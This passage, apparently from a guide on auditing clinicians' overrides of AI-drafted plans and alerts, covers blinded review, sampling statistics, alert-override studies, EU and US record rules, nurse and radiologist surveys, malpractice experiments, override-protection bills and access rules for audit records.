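Every quarter, the audit lead writes a one-page report ending in a decision. If reviewers keep finding that staff were right to override drafts for transplant patients, the department can ask the supplier for a fix and put those patients on the do-not-automate list until it arrives. If staff wrongly accept drafts with many kinds of fault, they probably need to read the case before seeing the AI draft, or to practice more without AI. If staff often override drafts that were correct, they should see those cases. "No change" is an acceptable decision if the report gives the evidence for it.

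The decision is the part of an audit most likely to be left out. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between patients and an AI coach, calls oversight that never changes the system "monitoring without learning". The people who receive the audit report therefore need the power to act on it. In the radiology example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the senior radiologists and safety staff who oversee the tool can restrict it, suspend it or demand an update.

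### Judging a case fairly

A reviewer who knows that a respected colleague approved a plan will find it harder to call the plan unsafe, so the reviewer should judge the AI's draft before learning what the clinician did with it. The audit software can shuffle the overrides and acceptances, hide the names and decisions, and show each draft with only the information available at the time. The reviewer marks the draft acceptable, unacceptable or impossible to judge, then opens the final plan and any recorded reason.

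*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) used a related form of blinding. Twenty experienced primary care physicians reviewed consultations without knowing whether an AI or a clinician had conducted them. They edited the proposed message to the patient where necessary, then rated how clinically significant their edits were. A department could use the same rating so that a draft needing a small correction counts less than one that could injure someone.

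Many cases have no single right answer, because two good planners can produce different plans for the same patient. The reviewer should ask whether a competent colleague could have approved each plan under the department's protocol, even if the reviewer would have done it differently. If both the AI's draft and the clinician's replacement pass, the override was a matter of preference, and the department should count it separately from right and wrong overrides. If there are many such cases, the department may be able to change the AI's settings to suit local preferences.

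For some tasks, the department can't tell until later whether a decision was right. A biopsy can show whether a thyroid nodule was cancer, but a patient is unlikely to have one if the doctor accepted an all-clear from the AI, so a wrong all-clear can stay hidden for years. The department can recheck the records of patients in its random sample after a year or two for later diagnoses.

Reviewers also make mistakes, so a second person should independently read some of the same cases. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when unacceptable drafts are rare. Suppose two reviewers each read 40 cases and each call two unacceptable, but they choose different ones. They agree on 36 of the 40, or 90%, yet they have not agreed on a single bad draft. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

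κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer accepted 95% of the drafts, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about −0.05, which means the reviewers agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. With a kappa this low, the department should rewrite its criteria before drawing any conclusion from the audit. It should also check that reviewers can see enough of the record to judge each case.

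### What 200 minutes a month can show

The department with 400 AI plans a month overrides 60, of which 20 are high-risk. Suppose 100 of the 340 plans it accepts are also high-risk. A reviewer reads all 20 high-risk overrides and a random sample of 30 high-risk acceptances. At four minutes per case, this takes 200 minutes. Reading the 40 low-risk overrides would take another 160 minutes.

Four minutes is enough to check a plan against the dose limits and look for an organ the AI has missed, but not to draw up an alternative plan. If a case needs longer, the reviewer should refer it to a departmental meeting rather than pass it just because the time is up.

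Suppose the reviewer finds no wrong acceptance among the 30. The true rate could still be well above zero. If a proportion *p* of high-risk acceptances is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen case is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 30 are sound is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

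A month with no wrong acceptances among 30 audited cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9.5%. A single wrong acceptance would raise that bound to about 15%. After three clean months, or 90 cases, the bound falls to about 3.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates the bound for a clean sample, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

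- **The selection is random.** If the reviewer picks cases that look interesting, or skips the ones with long notes, the bound does not apply.
- **The cases are independent.** If one software fault affects a whole batch of patients, 30 cases contain less information than the formula assumes.
- **The rate stays the same.** A major software update in the second month means that the department should start counting again.
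- **The reviewer recognises every wrong acceptance.** If reviewers notice only 80% of them, the department should divide the bounds by 0.8, which raises them to about 11.9% and 4.1%.

The formula also assumes the sample comes from an endless stream of cases, which suits predictions about future months. The limit is slightly lower for the 100 high-risk acceptances in that one month. If nine or more of them had been wrong, a random sample of 30 would have had less than a 5% chance of missing every error.

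A bound of 3.3% may be far too high for an error that could paralyse someone. The department could lower the bound to 1% by auditing more cases, but at this pace that would take ten months without finding an error. Where it needs more certainty than that, it should add a second check to every plan instead of relying on an audit.

The department should also decide in advance what result would make it act. For example, it could withdraw AI drafting for high-risk patients if the quarterly sample of 90 contains two or more wrong acceptances that could have caused serious harm. This rule would take effect in about 94% of quarters if the true rate of such acceptances were 5%, and in about 23% if it were 1%. A department that could tolerate a 1% rate would find 23% too often and might choose a threshold of three.

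Cutting one month's sample from 30 acceptances to 20 each quarter frees 40 minutes, enough for the second reader to reread ten cases within the same time budget. The quarterly bound rises only from 3.3% to 3.7%. Ten cases are too few to calculate a useful kappa, but a year gives 40.

### Cheap signals and their false alarms

Software can also pick out cases that deserve a look. Each of these signals is cheap to produce, and each has an innocent explanation.

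| Signal | Possible problem | Innocent explanation | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-risk plan approved within seconds | Nobody examined it | The doctor had already studied it with the dosimetrist | Read the plan |
| The same sentence on many overrides | Staff are pasting text to get past the form | The AI keeps making the same mistake | Open three of the cases |
| More overrides after an update | The new version is worse | Staff are using it for harder patients | Compare similar patients before and after |
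| No overrides for weeks | Nobody is checking | The AI is doing well on easy cases | Read more acceptances |

Most cases that a signal picks out will be fine. Suppose 5 of the month's 100 high-risk acceptances were wrong, and doctors approved 4 of those 5, along with 19 of the 95 sound plans, in under 20 seconds. The signal would then flag 23 plans, of which 4, or 17%, were wrong. Reviewing them is still a good use of 92 minutes, because 23 plans chosen at random would contain about one wrong acceptance on average.

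The signal misses one of the five, so it cannot replace the random sample. The department should also keep flagged cases out of its estimate of the error rate, because including them would make staff appear to accept far more bad plans than they do. If staff learn that the cut-off is 20 seconds, some will keep the window open slightly longer to avoid being flagged.

Flagging repeated override reasons works better when the software compares the sentences clinicians write and ignores the codes they select. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinicians chose one stock reason so often that a flag for repeated codes would have gone off almost constantly. Repeated sentences are rarer and more informative. If five doctors independently write that the AI left out a transplanted kidney, the error is probably in the AI.

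### How complaints and counts expose faulty alerts

Angry comments are especially useful for finding faulty alerts. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron and colleagues investigated whether the comments clinicians typed when overriding alerts could reveal which alerts had gone wrong. They read a sample of comments for each alert rule with at least ten comments. Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 were working properly.

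They then tested ways of finding the broken rules automatically. Ranking the rules by their number of comments was worse than a random order, with 8 broken rules in the top 20. Searching the comments for words that suggest irritation found 16, and a statistical classifier trained on the comments found 17. A hospital with no data scientists could therefore get most of the benefit from a word list. But it would need comments to search, and in many hospitals clinicians write hardly any.

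Comments can also show that an alert is correct but reaches the wrong person. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which primary care doctors overrode 59.6% of the time. In their 98 comments, some doctors disagreed with the advice or said the patient could not tolerate the drug. Others thought another physician should make the decision or complained that the alert interrupted their work. Only some of these complaints are reasons to change the medical advice. Sending the alert to someone else or showing it at a different time might resolve the rest.

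Counts can reveal faults that nobody has commented on. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, over six months. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. The team plotted how often each of the 11 appeared and looked for points where that frequency at least doubled or halved. Three had risen sharply, and the other eight were steady.

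The team showed the results to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff, who could often explain an alert immediately. One reminder to check a patient's medicines appeared when a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it, and clinicians overrode it 99% of the time. Diagnoses such as depression on a patient's long-term problem list triggered a suicide-risk alert, even if the patient was in hospital for something else. Several alerts existed to satisfy regulators, so a high override rate was not enough reason to remove them.

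One of the three rising alerts, which warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, surged in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Interviews with clinical staff suggested that the cause was the hospital ending its universal COVID-19 mask requirement at about that time. An AI tool can also start to fail because a department has bought a new scanner or changed a protocol, so the weekly chart should mark those dates as well as software updates.

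A small department needs to be more careful with the doubling rule. The Mayo Clinic's most overridden alerts appeared tens of thousands of times, so their frequency was very unlikely to double by chance. If a department averages five high-risk overrides a week, chance alone will produce ten or more in one or two weeks a year. The department would do better to compare whole quarters, or to wait for a second high week before investigating.

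Like any audit of overrides, this method would also miss AI that is wrong but convincing, because clinicians seldom override it. Al Wahsh and colleagues were looking for alerts that staff ignored, so they left out every alert on which a clinician took action.

### Sorting reasons with a language model

A language model could group the sentences in override records by theme. For example, the code "unusual anatomy" might cover 40 overrides across a hospital group, and the model could find that 12 of them involve a transplanted kidney. It could also separate complaints about the AI's medical content from complaints about a slow screen.

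There is little direct evidence on how well time-limited audits work for override reasons. The nearest recent guidance, *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, rejects having clinicians review every message because reviewers tire and make errors, but it also warns that occasional review will miss important failures. It recommends checking whether automated and human judgments agree more over time. In *Cranky comments*, a word list and a trained classifier performed similarly, which is a reason to try a simple search first.

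A hospital can test a model by having two people code 100 past override reasons and comparing the model's codes with theirs. If the model's codes differ from each person's about as often as the two people's codes differ from each other, the model is good enough to sort the recorded reasons. Someone should still read a random sample of the reasons it marks as unimportant, since errors there would otherwise go unnoticed.

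The model cannot check whether a reason is true without the scan and the AI's draft. It may rate a fluent but false explanation above a clumsy, accurate one, so it should never decide whether an override was right or remove a case from the monthly sample. The reasons may contain patient details, so the hospital should use only a system it has approved for clinical records.

A single department probably does not need the model. Twenty high-risk overrides a month produce 20 sentences, which a person can read in five minutes.

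### Records the law requires hospitals to keep

Under Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, list this alongside the duties to assign trained people to oversee the system and to monitor how it works. They expect most clinical AI tools to count as high-risk. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

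The August 2026 deadline that Dennstädt and colleagues give no longer applies, because the EU has since changed the dates. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. Medical devices have a separate deadline, according to National Law Review, so most software that plans radiotherapy will have until August 2028.

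A hospital that keeps only what Article 26(6) requires cannot carry out the audit described here, because the system's logs need not include the clinician's reason, and six months is too short for harm that appears late, as radiation damage often does. But keeping everything makes the useful records harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* advises against "indiscriminate defensive documentation" and sensibly suggests checking whether someone could reconstruct the case from the record. Hospitals should also agree with the supplier on who monitors what. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends dividing these duties in the purchase contract, and lists physicians' overrides, false alarms, missed findings and late diagnoses among the things to monitor.

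The relevant US rules apply to companies that want federal certification for their health-record software. They distinguish evidence-based decision support, such as a reminder that follows a guideline, from predictive tools, which include most AI. Drummond Group, which certifies such software, explains that developers of evidence-based support had to collect feedback from users and let the hospital export it. But ONC (2024), the federal office that runs the certification programme, noted that this rule did not cover evidence-based tools that used none of a specified set of patient data.

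Developers had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool and manage its risks. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, ends those disclosures. It also ends the duty to manage risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

An American hospital therefore cannot count on certification to give it the data for an audit of AI overrides, and should require the data in its contract instead. The supplier should agree to export every AI suggestion with its time and version, the clinician's action and any reason given, in a format that ordinary software can read. The export must include acceptances, because without them the hospital could not draw the random sample.

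## Protecting clinicians who override and controlling who sees the records

An auditor needs to know what each clinician did with each AI suggestion. But an employer could use the same record to discipline clinicians, a patient's lawyer could use it in court, and a manager could use it to rank staff. Clinicians who expect any of this may accept suggestions they doubt, or give vague reasons for overriding them.

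### Nurses who needed permission

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure the software had not taken his leukaemia into account. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, she believed she needed a physician's approval to depart from the sepsis protocol and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, at some risk of infecting him, and the test was negative. The hospital said that the protocol was only a recommendation, and that it would not discipline a nurse for overriding an algorithm unless the decision was "blatantly against standards of care". If both accounts are right, Beebe did not know about the rule that protected her.

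Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, refused to follow a sepsis alert. The alert had led the charge nurse to tell him to give an elderly woman intravenous fluids. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs, but the charge nurse told him to give it anyway. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment.

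Hart's patient was lucky that a doctor was within earshot. Rather than rely on luck, a hospital could let any nurse pause a step that an alert has triggered. It could also name a physician who must respond to the pause within a few minutes, because real sepsis needs urgent treatment.

These two nurses' accounts cannot show how common the problem is. The best figures come from a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against hospitals' use of AI. In it, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were not in patients' interests. Of those, 17% could override the prompt, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. So about one in six of all the nurses surveyed had received a prompt they thought was wrong and could not override on their own authority.

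In National Nurses United's 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses, 40% of those whose workplaces used scores to predict patients' outcomes or complications said they could not change a score. Nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer either survey.

Radiologists have more authority to disagree, but some still worry about the legal risk. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read brain scans remotely with an AI tool that looks for bleeding. Twenty-one of them (32%) felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool, although only two trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. One wrote that the tool could "frame" them. With so few respondents, the share among similar radiologists could be anywhere from 22% to 44%.

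Other staff object to being measured at all. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), call-centre nurses complain that workplace surveillance and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors.

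The surveys measure whether clinicians are allowed to override AI and whether they worry about discipline, but not how many clinicians employers have punished for an override. They therefore can't show whether the fear of discipline is proportionate.

### What mock jurors decided

The evidence on the fear of a lawsuit is better. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues had 1,334 members of the public read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist.

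| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overriding a correct AI finding left the radiologist in a worse position than having no AI. Even when the AI also missed the abnormality, at least half of the participants blamed the radiologist. Knowing the AI's error rate lowered that share in both cases, but it fell below half only for the brain bleed.

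Telling participants about false alarms helped the radiologist a lot in the brain-bleed case and only slightly in the cancer case. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and sympathise more with radiologists once they know it makes mistakes. A department should therefore keep dated error rates for each version of its tools, so that a radiologist's lawyer could show how often the tool had raised the same alarm falsely.

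In the team's next experiment, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's flag. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read it before the flag, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Recording a first opinion before seeing the AI's may therefore protect the clinician as well as the patient.

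Most malpractice claims settle out of court, so the researchers used invented cases. Their participants read a short summary and answered a question, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the experiments did not cover the many overrides that are right, which seldom lead to a lawsuit. They also did not test whether a written reason would have helped. Even so, Baird thinks the legal risk discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, which leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

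### When the AI's advice is unusual

AI can also recommend something that most doctors would not do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge such cases. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. They also recruited German physicians, because German judges rely heavily on independent experts the court appoints, whereas American juries decide between experts each side hires.

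Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
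|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accept | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Reject | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accept | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | Reject | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups gave their lowest ratings to doctors who rejected standard advice. When the advice was nonstandard, they rated accepting and rejecting it similarly. The differences were modest, and every average was above the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards judging even the lowest-rated decision reasonable.

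An override carries the most legal risk when it departs from both the AI's recommendation and usual practice. It may still be right for a particular patient, but the clinician should then record why the usual treatment did not suit that patient, because a reason that only criticises the AI does not explain the departure from usual practice.

### The chart and the audit file

A reason that colleagues need in order to treat the patient belongs in the patient's chart. Patients and their lawyers can usually obtain the chart, so the clinician should write the reason as a fact about the patient, such as "transplanted kidney in right pelvis", and leave out complaints about the software or a colleague.

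The reviewer's later opinion that an override was wrong belongs in an audit file separate from the patient's chart. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 can keep this file out of most lawsuits if the hospital prepares it for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and analyses safety reports. State laws may also protect peer review, in which clinicians assess colleagues' work. Neither protection normally covers the chart, and copying a chart entry into the audit file does not make the original confidential. Marking a file "confidential" is not enough to protect it, so the hospital's lawyers should set up the process before the first audit.

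Laws vary by state and country. In the European Union, patients and staff generally have a right to see their personal data, which could include parts of an audit file.

Hospitals also have to decide whether to keep the AI's findings. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some store them permanently with the scan. It also cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* compared keeping AI results in the patient's file with deleting them, but could not reproduce the real legal consequences of a mistake. Deleting the AI's output might protect a radiologist in one case but destroy the evidence that an override was justified in another.

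### The Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. It went to the health and labour committee. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The U.S. Senate bill covers software that follows clinical guidelines as well as software that learns from data. Employers would have to let health professionals override an output promptly when they judged it right for the patient or necessary to obey the law, and train staff in when and how to do so. A committee that includes any union, and has at least as many non-managers as managers, would advise on the policy and meet every quarter.

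Under the bill, employers could not punish someone for an override that complied with the policy. Punishment would include a worse schedule, a poor performance review or the loss of permission to work from home. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations, and staff could sue. The ban on punishment covers only overrides, so it would not directly protect a clinician whose employer blamed them for following the AI.

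The bill would also prohibit employers from sharing "override data" about a named professional or a group small enough for its members to be identified. The term covers data on following the AI as well as on departing from it. The bill makes exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their care and for legal cases about malpractice, negligence or any breach of the law, so a clinician's override record could still be used in court.

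The bill allows employers to review how well the AI performs, but does not specify whether the ban would stop a reviewer inside the hospital from receiving a colleague's named records. Hiding names until the reviewer has judged each case would be more consistent with the bill, though someone would still have to link the result to the right clinician.

### California's AB 2575 and its veto

California's legislature went further and passed a similar bill, AB 2575, in 2026. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, argued that staff were in a "double bind" because their employer may blame them for the harm if they follow a faulty AI, and they risk retaliation if they override it. The bill therefore protected workers who made either choice. According to the California Legislature's analysis of a later version, it banned retaliation "based solely on" either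 choice and let workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

Another clause of AB 2575 would have stopped developers and users of an AI system from arguing in court that a clinician's failure to override it relieved them of liability for harm to a patient. California law already stops them from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). National Nurses United (2026) said the clause would prevent companies from making health workers scapegoats.

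The California Hospital Association objected that a clinician who harmed a patient by overriding the AI would be "insulated from remedial actions". Ortega replied that clinicians would still have to meet the standard of care, and planned amendments clarifying that employers could discipline staff for other reasons. Sarah Rahman, a physician who oversees clinical software at an Oakland hospital, supported the aim but worried about the paperwork of treating low-risk and high-risk tools alike. State agencies expected the bill to cost them between $4.8 million and $10.6 million a year.

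Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, and he did not discuss the liability clause. He signed AB 1979 the same day, which protects clinicians' independent judgment but lacks AB 2575's ban on retaliation.

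The difficulty Newsom raised is real. If a hospital disciplines a nurse after a harmful override, someone has to decide whether the hospital is punishing disagreement or poor care, and that often takes clinical knowledge. But a hospital can solve this without waiting for a law by promising not to discipline anyone for an override made in good faith and within the standard of care, and by having clinicians from outside the department decide whether disputed cases meet that test. The same promise should cover staff who accept an AI suggestion, or it will give them a reason to override.

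### Logs as evidence in staffing disputes

Staff and managers may want the records for different purposes, even when staff are well protected from discipline. Ehsan and colleagues limited the radiotherapy log to clinicians, let them hide their names, and kept its data apart from performance measures. These rules stopped managers from using the log against staff, but staff could still use it to argue with managers, as the team that resisted a staff cut did. Another participant used the log as evidence when administrators questioned whether the hospital needed two physicists per shift.

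There is a good case for allowing this. People have more reason to write careful notes when the notes may protect their jobs, and the number of people checking plans affects safety. A manager who wants to remove a checker should know about the 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI reportedly missed in one month. Staff in the study also felt unable to confront management openly, and some described the log as a way to defend their work through the hospital's own quality procedures.

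The argument against it is that physicists defending their posts have little reason to record the times when the AI was right and they were wrong. Managers can also distort the log if they treat a low override rate as proof that fewer checkers are needed, because staff can then protect their jobs by overriding more. Managers in the study could not read the log, so they had no direct way to check the 23 breaches or find out how many a single physicist would have caught.

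It is better to settle staffing disputes with figures from outside the log than to bar staff from mentioning it, which would hide real dangers. A hospital considering a cut could have two physicists check the same random set of plans, one after the other, and count the serious faults that only the second found. If the second physicist found three in 200 plans, staff and managers could argue about whether three was too many without suspecting each other of choosing the cases. They should agree on the method before anyone sees the result.

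### Who may see what

A department can write its access rules on one page and show them to staff before it records the first override.

| Who | What they see | Clinicians' names |
|---|---|---|
| Staff treating the patient | The reason in the chart | Yes, so they can ask questions |
| Monthly reviewer | Cases in the audit | No |
| Audit lead | The whole audit file | Yes, to give each clinician private feedback |
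| Other clinicians in the department | Cases chosen for teaching | Only if the clinician agrees |
| Managers and staff representatives | Totals and the quarterly report | No |
| Supplier | AI suggestions and reasons, without patients' details | No |
| Human resources | Nothing routinely | Only after a serious incident |

Hiding a clinician's name does little to protect them in a team of three, where everyone knows who treats which patients. Totals can identify people too. If a report gives the number of overrides for a department of six and for its five doctors, anyone can subtract to find the sixth person's figure. A sensible minimum is to publish no total for fewer than five people and to check that nobody can work out the total for a smaller group from the published figures. In a small department, the reviewer could come from another hospital.

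Nobody should rank clinicians by override rate. Suppose ten equally careful doctors each receive 20 high-risk suggestions and have a 15% chance of overriding each one. By luck alone, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will override six or more, and a 33% chance that at least one will override none. A manager might call the first doctor obstructive and the second careless. The emails in the antibiotic trial also compared clinicians with their peers, but they counted prescriptions known to be inappropriate. An override may be what the patient needed, so feedback should concern cases a reviewer has judged.

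The hospital keeps the reason in the chart for as long as it keeps the chart. In the audit file, the department could delete the list linking cases to clinicians after one year and keep the unnamed cases for as long as late harm might appear. Investigators could still find the clinician's name in the chart. The hospital must also keep the AI system's logs for any minimum period the law requires. Once anyone expects a lawsuit or an official investigation, the hospital must stop deleting the relevant records.

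After a serious incident, investigators should be able to see the records for the patient concerned, but not the clinician's whole history. A serious incident could mean a death, permanent harm, or a near miss that might have caused either. The head of patient safety and a staff representative would both approve access, tell the clinician, and log who viewed which records. Investigators would first ask what the AI showed, how much time the clinician had, and whether the rules were clear. They would request older records only if they suspected a pattern, and would refer the case to human resources only if they found recklessness or a falsified record.

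No local rule can block a valid court order. Staff should know this from the start, because a promise of complete secrecy would fail when they most relied on it.
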